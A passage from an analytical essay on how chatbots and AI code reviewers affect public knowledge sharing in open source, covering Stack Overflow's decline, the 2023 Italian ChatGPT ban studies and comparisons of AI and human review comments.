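Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether the missing posts were mostly poor ones. They scored each post by subtracting downvotes from upvotes five weeks after it appeared. If ChatGPT had replaced bad questions, the share with negative scores should have fallen, but it stayed flat. The share with positive scores rose slightly and briefly, and answer scores didn't change. Duplicates cannot explain the decline either, because they make up only about 3% of posts by an earlier estimate.

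But votes are a limited measure of quality. A clear question about sorting a list can earn upvotes even if the site has covered sorting many times. Burtch and colleagues found that the remaining questions became more complex, but they measured complexity by the frequency of words with six or more letters, a crude measure. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes more informative research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li. They found that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672.

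These results are compatible if the first questions to disappear were mostly decent ones on familiar subjects. In that case, less new knowledge was lost in those months than the drop in posts suggests. But that can't still be true in 2026. Sharma and Li's figures imply that people used to ask about 43,000 questions a month that combined topics in new ways, more than forty times the total number of questions asked in September 2026. Even if every remaining question did so, most questions of that kind would have disappeared.

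### Why Reddit held up at first

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit forums covering the same programming topics and found no sign of a decline in posts. Their explanation is that Stack Overflow exists purely to exchange information, whereas Reddit's developer communities have stronger social bonds, which a chatbot does not easily replace.

Social ties are a plausible explanation for Reddit's steady posting, but the researchers did not test it directly. They counted all posts, including news, opinions and personal projects, as well as any discussion of ChatGPT itself, so technical questions could have fallen while the total held steady. The data also stop in mid-March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit result therefore shows that chatbots did not immediately reduce posting in every programming community, but it is weak evidence on whether social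 ties still keep people posting.

### From forums to issue trackers

An issue tracker shares features with both sites. Some people ask one question and never return, as on Stack Overflow, while maintainers and regular contributors may have known one another for years. How easily a chatbot can replace an issue also depends on what the issue is for.

| Kind of issue | What AI can settle in private | What still needs the project |
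|---|---|---|
| Usage question | Often the whole question | Correcting the documentation that misled the user |
| Bug report | A workaround, or a fix to the user's own copy | A fix for everyone |
| Feature request | A private script or modified version | Deciding whether the feature belongs in the project |

Usage questions are the easiest to replace, but chatbots may also reduce bug reports. Although only the project can repair the official version, a user with a good workaround may not bother to report the bug, as the spreadsheet example shows. Coding agents make this more likely, since they can repair a user's own copy of the library. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents an economic model of a related problem. In the model, "vibe coding", which means describing the software one wants and letting AI write it, makes software cheaper to produce but also erodes the user engagement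 that sustains volunteer work. Such a model can show how this loss might occur, but measuring its size requires data.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Stack Overflow posting fell more for programming languages with more GitHub repositories (a correlation of −0.45 across 69 languages), probably because ChatGPT was trained on more examples of those languages. If so, questions about popular libraries should have moved to chatbots before questions about obscure ones. This difference has probably narrowed, because an agent that can read a small library's source code depends less on its training data.

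There is little direct evidence on issue trackers. Bonabi and colleagues count newly opened issues in their study of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, but the count does not show how many were questions. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examines 25,227 issues about AI from 2021 to 2026 in the repository of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Most are about practical matters such as configuration, reliability and logging in, which is consistent with people continuing to report problems they cannot solve alone. But because all of these issues are about AI, they can't show whether people stopped asking about other topics.

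A better test would count questions and bug reports separately in the same projects over several years. It would need to include GitHub Discussions, because a project that moves its questions there would otherwise appear to receive fewer of them. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect that usage questions have fallen in many projects, but the Stack Overflow percentages are a poor guide to how much.

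### Private conversations that become public

Developers can also bring knowledge from chatbots back to repositories. In May 2023, OpenAI introduced public links for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and developers began posting them in issues and pull requests. For *An Empirical Study on Developers' Shared Conversations with ChatGPT*, Hao, Hasan and colleagues (2024) read 580 of these conversations, 370 from issues and 210 from pull requests. Their work on the reasons for sharing also appeared as *Mapping Why and How Developers Share AI-Generated Conversations on GitHub*.

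In one case, a reviewer who wanted a contributor to use Day.js, a library for handling dates, asked ChatGPT how to rewrite one line with it and posted the conversation. The contributor adopted the code. The chatbot may have made this feedback more instructive, because a busy reviewer might otherwise have written only "please use Day.js".

Hao and colleagues also categorized the opening prompts. Of the software engineering prompts from issues, 27% were requests for code, 22% were how-to questions and 14% were questions about a concept. People often ask such questions in public forums, and in these cases the chatbot's answers still became public.

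But shared chatbot conversations are too rare to make up for the missing questions. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) found that sharing on GitHub peaked around August 2023, only three months after the feature appeared, and that few of the links were in GitHub Discussions. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected 6,491 distinct, working conversations from GitHub, including 2,008 from issues and 760 from pull requests. Stack Overflow received about 548,000 fewer questions in 2023 than in 2022. The GitHub collection is incomplete and excludes answers pasted without a link, but it would have to be missing hundreds of thousands of conversations to close that gap.

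Links to shared chatbot conversations can also break. In *DevGPT* (2023), the dataset that Hao and colleagues used, 16 of 228 links in issue descriptions did not open, although the sharing feature was only months old. Later readers of those issues can see that a conversation was shared but cannot read the answer.

The ChatGPT answers that developers share in issues are not always useful. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) examined 1,152 conversations in 1,012 issues and found that developers used ChatGPT's code unchanged to resolve only 5.83% of the issues. That figure excludes code they adapted and explanations that helped them write their own. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) cites threads where the shared answer was generic, outdated, irrelevant or made up. When a developer posts a wrong answer, though, someone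 who knows the project can correct it.

More developers say they would share their chatbot conversations than seem to do so. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 68% of surveyed developers were willing to share their chat history, yet the reasoning behind AI-assisted changes was usually not visible in the repository. The paper recommends short summaries in pull-request descriptions instead of full transcripts. A summary may well be better for later readers, since few people want to read through someone else's failed prompts to find one useful explanation.

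### What newcomers learn by asking in public

Public questions also teach people who did not ask them. Someone who reads a project's old issues learns what others struggled with and how the maintainers think, including things they would not have known to ask about. People who ask maintainers directly can also learn more than they asked for. If a newcomer asks how to silence a warning, a chatbot may give correct instructions, while a maintainer may explain that the warning means the program is losing data. A good chatbot might mention this too, but it is less likely to if the project has never documented the reason for the warning.

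Newcomers also get to know people through public feedback. A chatbot's private answer may contain the same information, but it doesn't introduce them to anyone. The learning theorists Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger used the term "legitimate peripheral participation" to describe how newcomers to a craft learn by doing small tasks alongside experienced members. *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities* (Savva, 2026) applies this idea to LLVM, a project that provides tools for translating source code into machine instructions. Open-source newcomers typically report a bug or submit a minor fix, get feedback from experienced reviewers, and take on more responsibility over time.

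Savva analyzed 195 replies from four forum threads, dated May 2024 to February 2026, in which LLVM members debated a policy on AI tools. Core members defended review as a way of building relationships, and members remained concerned throughout about whether contributors understood their own code. The replies are good evidence of members' concerns, but Savva did not measure whether newcomers who use AI learn less.

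Asking in public often went badly, too. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. For many beginners, a chatbot therefore replaces a question that would have gone unanswered rather than help from a patient mentor, and it may help some of them make a first contribution they would never have attempted otherwise. But Burtch and colleagues note that non-experts have the most trouble recognizing a chatbot's mistakes, and in a private conversation nobody else can notice them.

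Researchers disagree about whether newcomers were the ones who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users dropped out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the user had posted before. Relative to comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by 8%, while posts by people with between one and 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. The results may differ partly because account age and posting history measure different things, since an old account can belong to someone who has never posted. The second result could also mean that people still ask once but return less often, and a project needs newcomers to return to become regular contributors.

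## The 2023 ChatGPT ban in Italy as a test

For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy could not officially use ChatGPT, while people in nearby countries could. Because nobody chose to be affected, the ban offers a rare chance to see how a chatbot changes public activity on GitHub. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing by 9.6%, but this figure comes from comparing two periods in which Italians had ChatGPT, and the weeks without it show no clear change. If their conclusion is right, chatbots add to discussion in repositories, whereas they seem to have reduced it on Stack Overflow.

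### Three countries over 16 weeks

The Italian data protection authority announced the ban on March 31, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023) quoted reports that the authority objected to a recent data breach and the lack of an age check. OpenAI restored access on April 28 after meeting the authority's conditions, according to Fortune (2023).

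Bonabi and colleagues collected the weekly public activity of GitHub users whose profiles placed them in Italy, France or Portugal from February 4 to May 26, 2023. This period covers the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They excluded users who had no public activity in that time, leaving 88,022 people: 21,151 in Italy, 53,918 in France and 12,953 in Portugal. They chose France and Portugal for comparison because both are similar to Italy in income per head and the economic importance of their software industries, follow the same EU rules, and do not have English as their main language.

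Their measure of knowledge sharing adds up the pull requests a person reviewed, the issues they opened, and the GitHub Discussions they started or joined. Italians averaged 0.32 reviews, 0.16 issues and 0.01 discussions a week, so reviews make up about two-thirds of the total and discussions almost none. Comments on issues and pull requests do not count. In the spreadsheet example, the total would include the user's crash report but not the maintainer's explanation of how the file format stores dates.

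The Italian and foreign groups could still contain different kinds of developers, so Bonabi and colleagues also matched them. They used each user's profile, past activity and programming languages to estimate the probability that the user was in Italy, then compared Italians with foreign users who had almost the same probability. Before matching, Italians averaged 3.96 contributions to private repositories and foreign users averaged 5.20. After matching, the averages were 3.96 and 3.98.

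Their model extends the difference-in-differences equation given earlier by treating the ban and its aftermath separately:

log(expected actions of developer *i* in week *t*) = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *β*₁ × Banᵢₜ + *β*₂ × Liftᵢₜ + *δ* × *W*ᵢₜ

As before, *a*ᵢ and *g*ₜ account for the developer and the week. Ban is 1 for Italians during the four weeks of the ban, and Lift is 1 for Italians during the four weeks after it. Both are otherwise 0. *W* adjusts for public holidays by counting the working days that week in the developer's country. *β*₁ and *β*₂ convert to incidence rate ratios in the same way as *β*.

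This is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, including counts that are often zero. Because it has a separate term for each user, people whose count is zero every week contribute nothing to the estimate. Many developers write code in public but never review anyone else's, and excluding them is probably the main reason the knowledge-sharing estimate uses 132,598 weekly observations while the productivity estimate uses 298,632.

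### What changed during and after the ban

Both columns below show how Italians' activity changed from before the ban, minus the change in the other two countries. Standard errors, in parentheses, measure how much an estimate could vary by chance. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Outcome | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (new repositories, commits and pull requests) | 0.936 (0.021) | 0.993 (0.026) |
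| Knowledge sharing | 0.972 (0.035) | 1.096 (0.050) |
| Programming languages new to the user | 0.916 (0.047) | 1.013 (0.054) |

Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and then recovered. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban, but it was 9.6% higher in the four weeks after the ban than before it. Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is significant only at the 10% level.

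Bonabi and colleagues then split users by how long they had been on GitHub.

| Time on GitHub | Productivity during the ban | Knowledge sharing during the ban | Knowledge sharing after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.950 |
| Middle half | 0.950 | 1.033 | 1.223 |
| Longest quarter | 1.004 | 0.954 | 1.030 |

Of these ratios, only the 15.2% fall in productivity among the newest users and the 22.3% rise in knowledge sharing among users of medium tenure are significant at the 5% level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the middle group knows enough to use ChatGPT well and still wants to learn from others, while novices may lack the confidence to join in and veterans may rely on their own expertise and contacts. This is plausible, but a test of whether the three groups differed in knowledge sharing after the ban gives a p-value of 0.077, so the evidence that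 the middle group was different is weak.

### The released-capacity explanation

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT saves developers time and effort, and that developers spend some of this "released capacity" on helping others. They add that a chatbot can help more directly by explaining unfamiliar code to a reviewer, or by helping someone who is not fluent in English write a clear issue, which could matter in Italy. They acknowledge that ChatGPT could instead reduce knowledge sharing, since volunteers may review less if they think a machine can do it, or may take their problems to the chatbot instead of the project.

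These results fit the released-capacity explanation poorly, although the idea is reasonable. If saved time drives knowledge sharing, the people who save the most time should share more when they get the tool back. Novices lost the most productivity during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been saving them the most effort, yet their knowledge sharing did not rise afterwards. The middle group did share more afterwards, but its productivity hardly changed when ChatGPT was withdrawn (0.950, not significant) or when it came back (0.991). This group also shared slightly more during the ban than before it, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

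GitHub's records also don't show how long developers spent on each task, so we can't tell from them whether a review used time that ChatGPT had freed. A more convincing test would be to survey developers about their hours, or to check whether the developers whose coding slowed most during the ban were the ones who reviewed more after it.

### Access compared with access

Italians had access to ChatGPT before and after the ban, so the post-ban ratio of 1.096 compares four weeks of access with eight earlier weeks of access. If ChatGPT had a steady effect on knowledge sharing, that effect would have disappeared during the ban and returned afterwards, and the post-ban ratio would be close to 1.

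Bonabi and colleagues make the same argument about productivity. They expected it to return to its old level, because regaining ChatGPT would not necessarily make developers more productive than they were before they lost it. By that reasoning, knowledge sharing should also have returned to its old level.

The headline figures also come from different comparisons. The 6.4% for productivity and 8.4% for new languages are losses during the ban, while the 9.6% for knowledge sharing is a gain after it. Using the ban weeks throughout would make the knowledge-sharing figure 2.8%, which is not significant. Using the later weeks throughout would make the productivity figure −0.7%.

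The most direct test of the headline claim, that access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing by 9.6%, is what happened when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Knowledge sharing fell by an estimated 2.8%, with a 95% range from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 4%. That range includes no effect. It also just includes the 8.8% fall expected if the claim is right (1 / 1.096 = 0.912). The ban weeks therefore do not refute the claim, but they give it little support.

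One could instead compare the weeks after the ban with the ban period, which does compare access with no access. That gives a rise of almost 13% (1.096 / 0.972 = 1.128). But it doesn't explain why Italians shared so much more after the ban than before it, when they had the same tool in both periods.

Reviewers may have put off work during the ban and then caught up, but this could explain less than a third of the later rise. A 2.8% shortfall over four weeks adds up to about 11% of one normal week's activity, while a 9.6% surplus over four weeks adds up to about 38%. The publicity around the ban may also have brought ChatGPT new Italian users. In that case, ChatGPT would have contributed to the rise, but the rise would not measure how access affects a typical developer. Bonabi and colleagues can't check this because they don't know who used ChatGPT.

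Alternatively, Italians may have been busier in May for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. They created 9.9% more repositories after the ban than before it, but no fewer during it (1.021). The same pattern in a second activity could be another delayed effect of ChatGPT, but could also reflect something else about that month in Italy.

### How firm the rise is

The 9.6% is uncertain even as a description of what happened in May, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 20%. Relative to the last week before the ban, the ratios for the four weeks after it were 1.033, 1.058, 1.209 and 1.106. Only the 1.209 is significant on its own, and the other three average about 1.07. The ratio was 1.100 eight weeks before the ban, so a difference of about this size had occurred before any ban.

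The week with the ratio of 1.209 ran from May 13 to 19. May 18 was Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy, and many French workers also take the Friday off. French users made up four-fifths of the comparison group before matching, so if they reviewed less during their long weekend, Italians would appear to review more. The model adjusts for official working days but not for an unofficial Friday off. Productivity showed no similar jump that week (1.006), which counts against this explanation. However, people might write code for fun on a long weekend and leave reviews until they are back at work.

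A more general problem is that the ban happened once, in one country. Bonabi and colleagues cluster their standard errors by user, which accounts for similarities between one person's weeks but treats developers in the same country as independent of one another. If university deadlines or a large Italian project made many of them busier in May, the activity of thousands of developers would change together, and the standard errors would be too small.

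Suppose that activity in one country typically drifts by 5% relative to its neighbors over a couple of months. Combining this with the reported error of about 4.6% (as the square root of the sum of squares) gives a total error of about 6.8%, and a rise of 9.6% would no longer be statistically significant. The 5% is invented, and three countries are too few to estimate the real figure. Researchers could gauge the drift better by repeating the analysis as if the ban had happened in France, or in the spring of 2022, and counting how often the ratio reached 1.096. Bonabi and colleagues' robustness checks do not include such a test.

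The rise is also small in absolute terms. Italians averaged 0.48 knowledge-sharing actions a week, and 9.6% of that is 0.046, or one extra action per developer about every 22 weeks. Among 100 developers, 48 actions a week would become about 53, and perhaps three of the extra five would be reviews.

Even that may be too high, because the 0.48 is an average over 133,400 weekly observations, while 21,151 Italians over 16 weeks should produce about 338,000. Bonabi and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the average may leave out many weeks in which a user did nothing. The figures they used for matching, which cover only the weeks before the ban, add up to about 0.27 actions a week for Italians. On that basis, the rise amounts to one extra action per developer every 38 weeks. Few developers would notice that, but if the effect is real, a rise of almost 10% across all open-source projects would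 still matter because it would add a great many reviews.

### Whether Italian developers went without a chatbot

A ban can test ChatGPT's effects only if people stopped using it. Bonabi and colleagues write that no other general-purpose language model was publicly available in the three countries at the time. They base this on the release dates of Google's Bard, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude, but omit Microsoft's Bing, which had gained ChatGPT's technology the month before the ban, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT banned in Italy over privacy concerns*. Users on the OpenAI forum reported that Bing still worked in Italy, as did OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to its models. Forum posts are informal evidence, but these users were describing what they could access themselves. The claim that Italians had no alternative is therefore probably wrong, especially for programmers,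 who could easily use the API.

The other main research on the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), gives a different list, saying that Italians could still use Claude and Bard. This is probably a mistake, since Bonabi and colleagues say both were released in Europe after the ban, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024.

Italians could also keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on April 3, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of interest in VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than it would have been without the ban. Over that week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are.

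Bonabi and colleagues try to limit the effect of VPNs by looking only at the first week of the ban, when they assume few people had one yet. But interest in VPNs peaked at the start of that week, so VPN use probably affected it too. Knowledge sharing fell by an estimated 12% that week (0.880, significant only at the 10% level). In their week-by-week estimates, it was back to normal by the second week. Developers may have shared less until they found a way around the ban, or the pattern may be noise.

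Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether Italians switched to GitHub Copilot, which the ban did not affect. If many had, the ban should have had less effect on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported. They found similar results for supported and unsupported languages and concluded that few people switched. For knowledge sharing, however, the rise after the ban is not significant in either group. The estimate for supported languages is 1.058 (standard error 0.046), about as precise as the main result but only a little over half the size. The estimate for unsupported languages is 1.235, but its standard error of 0.251 makes it almost uninformative.

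All these workarounds would make the ban's effect look smaller than the effect of losing chatbots entirely, so they could be hiding a real fall in knowledge sharing during the ban. This reasoning does not apply to the 9.6% figure, though, because it compares two periods when Italians had official access to ChatGPT.

### Half the output, or no loss at all

Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban twice and reached very different results. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which they finished while the ban was still in force, they report that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They attribute the fall to time spent getting around the ban.

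The 50% fall is in releases, which are packaged versions of a program that others can download and are published rarely. The study covers 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France and records whether each published a release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of doing so averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Italy had about 960 such users, so the fall amounts to about 23 fewer occasions over two days on which one of them published a release. The 95% range for the percentage fall is roughly 10% to 90%. Broader measures of output, such as commits and pull requests, did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly for users without an organization.

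The 2024 version replaces the earlier one. It adds Spain to the comparison and covers 36,358 users over four working days before the ban (March 27 to 30) and four during it (April 3 to 6). Its main measure, previously releases alone, is whether a user did any of several kinds of work on a given day, including committing code and closing issues or pull requests. This measure did not change significantly for users as a whole.

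Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. They also scored much higher on a measure of merged pull requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving less experienced programmers faulty code they could not recognize as faulty. They cite research in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

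There are two reasons to doubt that the newer users' work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat the merge measure as a sign of quality because it is meant to show the share of pull requests a project accepts. But its average is 2.6%, almost the same as the share of days on which these users merged anything, so it seems to count days without a pull request as zero. If so, it mostly reflects how often people merge, not how good their code is. Another version of the measure, based on the pull requests users opened, shows no significant change.

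The second reason comes from the paper's placebo test, which sets the start of the ban a week early. In the week of March 27, Italians as a whole already scored significantly lower on the merge measure, relative to other countries, than in the week before. The real comparison uses the week of March 27 as its baseline, so some of the apparent improvement may be a return to normal.

Users with older accounts became 0.8 percentage points less likely to close issues, from an average of 2%. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a small loss on routine work. The size of the estimated drop depends on whether the model gives Italy and the other countries separate linear trends over the eight days. Without them, the drop for these users is 0.4 points, and the drop for all users shrinks from 0.45 points to 0.05.

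| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main result | First 2 working days of the ban | First 4 working days of the ban | 4 weeks of the ban and 4 weeks after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any of several kinds of work that day | Number of actions a week |
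| Output without ChatGPT | Down about 50% for users with an organization | No clear change overall; up about 8% for newer accounts | Down 6.4% overall; down 15.2% for the newest accounts |

The change from 2023 to 2024 is easy to explain. A few dozen missing releases can halve a two-day count of releases but barely change a measure made up mostly of ordinary commits, especially one that covers a longer period and four times as many users.

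The disagreement with Bonabi and colleagues is more puzzling. They argue that four days are too short to see effects on work that goes through cycles of design, coding and feedback. But when they limit their own analysis to the first week of the ban, productivity falls by 8.7%, more than over the full four weeks. That week includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss.

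The measures may explain more of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly ask whether a user did anything on a given day, so someone who makes 50 commits counts the same as someone who makes one. A Poisson regression on counts gives far more weight to the busiest users. If a few heavy users cut back while many light users became slightly more active, both results could be right. The groups also differ, since "less experienced" covers about half of the users in one study and novices are the newest quarter in the other. Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each comparison country in turn, so the difference is unlikely to come from Spain's long Easter break, which would make Italians look busier by comparison. Applying both measures to the same users would be the simplest way to settle the question.

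### Comments during the ban

The 2024 version also records whether a user commented on an issue, pull request or commit on a given day, which Bonabi and colleagues leave out. Users did so on 6.4% of days on average, and the estimated change from the ban was less than 0.1 percentage points. The 95% range extends about 0.8 points either way, so the result rules out a collapse in commenting but not a 10% relative change.

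Kreitmeir and Raschky also ran a narrower analysis of 11,938 users in repositories that had contributors from both Italy and the comparison countries, so they could compare people working on the same project. In this sample, Italians became about 14% more likely to comment after losing ChatGPT, an increase of 0.27 percentage points from an average of 1.9%. This would make sense if developers who could not ask a chatbot asked each other instead, as the Stack Overflow results suggest. But the increase is one of 40 estimates for this sample, and chance alone would make about two of them significant at the 5% level.

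GH Archive has the comments from 2023, so researchers could add them to Bonabi and colleagues' measure for all 16 weeks and label what they contain. If Italians commented more during the ban and returned to normal afterward, access to ChatGPT would be reducing the activity most likely to contain explanations, even if the number of reviews didn't change.

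## Feedback written by AI reviewers

An AI reviewer adds comments to a project's public record, unlike a private chatbot, so the project could gain public explanations even if its developers write fewer. This depends on what the comments contain and whether anyone acts on or answers them.

Review comments written by AI are now common. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 93% of 2,590 respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they review, and 82% had used AI in their own reviews.

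### From changed lines to posted comments

Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT-CodeReview, an early and popular tool. A project adds a short configuration file to its repository, and the tool then runs whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. It compares the code before the change with the latest version to find the changed lines, and goes through them one file at a time. It skips files the project has excluded and splits changes that are too long for the model. It prompts a language model to identify bug risks and suggest improvements in each piece, then posts the model's answer as a comment at the end of that file's changes.

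Of the 16 tools that Sun and colleagues examined, 11 also gave the model some context, such as the pull request's title and description. The rest sent little beyond the changed lines, and a common result was the comment "Without more context, it is difficult to provide further suggestions". In the spreadsheet example, a tool like this could detect that the function returns an empty value for early dates, but it would not have access to the project's rule about logging a warning.

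Newer AI reviewers are agents that can plan a review and use development tools. They can open other files, so they might find a project's rules in its contributing guide, but they can't find rules that nobody has written down.

The human reviewer in the spreadsheet example asked a question, waited for the answer and then explained the rule. AI reviewers usually post their complete verdict at once, though some can reply. Sun and colleagues describe such an exchange in aeon, a library for analyzing data recorded over time. An AI reviewer proposed testing that a thinned-out data series keeps exactly the same first and last points. An experienced developer objected that thinning drops points and that an exact comparison would fail because of rounding. The AI reviewer then proposed a test with a small tolerance, which the developer adopted. Later readers can find the reason for the tolerance in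 the thread, as they could if two people had discussed it.

### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Zhong and colleagues conducted the largest comparison of human and AI comments. They collected 278,790 inline conversations, dating from 2022 to November 2025, from 54,330 pull requests in 300 projects.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 123,393 | 155,397 |
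| First comments that transfer knowledge | 4–6% | Almost none |
| First comments that point out a weakness and propose a fix without asking anything | 31–32% | 88–95% |
| Reading ease (out of 100, higher is easier) | 67–73 | 43–44 |
| Conversations that end after the first comment | 51% on human-written code | 85–87% |
| Conversations that include replacement code | 21% | 57% |
| Replacement code adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |

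More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or fixing defects. Human reviewers wrote about these too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why the author was removing something. In their knowledge-transfer comments, they typically pointed the author to something in the project, such as an existing configuration file to follow.

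Even human reviewers rarely gave explanations. They did so in 4–6% of comments, which is between 5,000 and 7,400 comments, or about 20 per project over almost four years, not counting explanations in replies.

People could still learn from AI comments, even though almost none were labelled as knowledge transfer. Each comment got only one label, so one that explains why a function crashes on an empty list would count as defect detection, even if it taught the author something about the language. Because AI reviewers usually give both a diagnosis and a fix, many of their comments probably contain some general explanation. The figures are better evidence that AI reviewers seldom pass on knowledge about the project itself, which readers can't easily get from a chatbot.

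The short AI conversations are also ambiguous, because an author who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying. But when AI reviewed human-written code, only 24.5% of conversations led to a related merged change, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed it. Most AI comments therefore got neither a reply nor an edit.

People exchanged 11.8% more comments when they reviewed AI-written code, or about 1.97 per conversation instead of 1.76. More comments do not necessarily mean more knowledge sharing. In the example that Zhong and colleagues print, the reviewer asks a coding agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent agrees but then cannot open one, and the conversation runs to 16 turns that contain very little to help a later reader.

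All 300 projects had at least 100 pull requests with AI reviews, so the results leave out projects that tried an AI reviewer briefly and removed it. The comments may have been less useful in those projects.

The two groups of comments also come from different periods. The human comments go back to 2022, but Zhong and colleagues count a tool's comments only from the date it gained agent abilities, which was May 2025 for GitHub's Copilot. Part of the difference could therefore come from changes over time. For instance, people in 2025 may have stopped commenting on formatting because a bot already did, and pooling their comments with those from 2022 would hide that shift.

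### Which comments change the code

The projects got roughly as many adopted code suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, although developers adopted only 16.6% of the AI suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. AI reviewers proposed replacement code 88,011 times and people did so 25,673 times, so about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 from people were adopted. Developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,000 from people.

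Zhong and colleagues examined why 383 AI suggestions were not adopted. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was incorrect, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or someone had already handled the problem. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment may have been useful even though the suggestion counts as unadopted. These shares come from conversations in which someone responded, so they may not apply to the majority of AI comments, which get no response.

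Among the human suggestions, those that transferred knowledge were adopted most often (75.8% of 2,038). They typically told the author about a renamed class or a convention in the repository. AI reviewers made hardly any suggestions of this kind.

Sun and colleagues had found an even wider gap with older tools. They identified 178 repositories that had at least 50 pull requests and had set up one of the 16 tools. They found no AI comments in more than a third of these repositories and collected 22,326 from the rest. To compare AI comments with human ones, they kept 4,486 English-language AI comments on merged pull requests and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 repositories and periods. Matching the periods avoids comparing comments from different years.

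| Source of the comment | What a comment covers | Comments that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | A whole file | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | A whole file | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Particular lines | 6.5% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | Particular lines | 19.2% |
| People | Particular lines | 60.0% |

The percentages are shares of all comments, including praise and remarks too vague to act on. Sun and colleagues then looked only at AI comments that an author could have acted on. Of those that were more than half code, 23.2% led to a change, compared with 4.2% of those with no code. In ChatGPT-CodeReview, 12.8% of comments from reviews that a developer had requested led to changes, compared with 6.8% of those from automatic reviews. This difference may be due more to the developers than to the comments, since people who request a review are more likely to want one.

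Contributors with at most 124 earlier commits to the project acted on 16.1% of the AI comments, while those with more than about 1,000 acted on 3.3%. The less experienced contributors may be learning things from AI reviewers that veterans already know, or they may be deferring to a machine even when it is wrong, as they may do with a chatbot. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a bad suggestion counts as a success if someone adopts it.

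These tools used models that are now old. ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments led to changes 5.5% of the time with GPT-3.5-series models and 16.4% of the time with GPT-4-series models, so better models seem to help a lot. But only 1.1% of code-review-gpt's comments led to changes, even though it always used GPT-4-series models, which suggests that a good model cannot make up for a poorly designed tool. The prompt for CodeRabbit's tool was more than 400 words long and included an instruction to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's prompt was about two sentences long.

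The 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues report covers tools up to November 2025 and is probably too low for the best AI reviewers a year later. But AI reviewers had apparently not caught up with human reviewers by mid-2026. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites 2026 research by Hong Yi Lin and colleagues, who found that developers accept only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions.

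### Maintainers' workload after adopting Copilot's reviewer

An AI reviewer whose comments teach little could still help knowledge sharing by giving maintainers more time to explain things. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines how maintainers' work changed after they began using Copilot's reviewer, which GitHub released as a public preview in February 2025.

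Xu and colleagues followed maintainers of 3,937 repositories, mostly written in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. They counted a maintainer as an adopter once Copilot appeared in a review of a pull request the maintainer handled. There were 689 adopters and 1,902 maintainers who never adopted. The analysis used a newer difference-in-differences method designed for staggered adoption.

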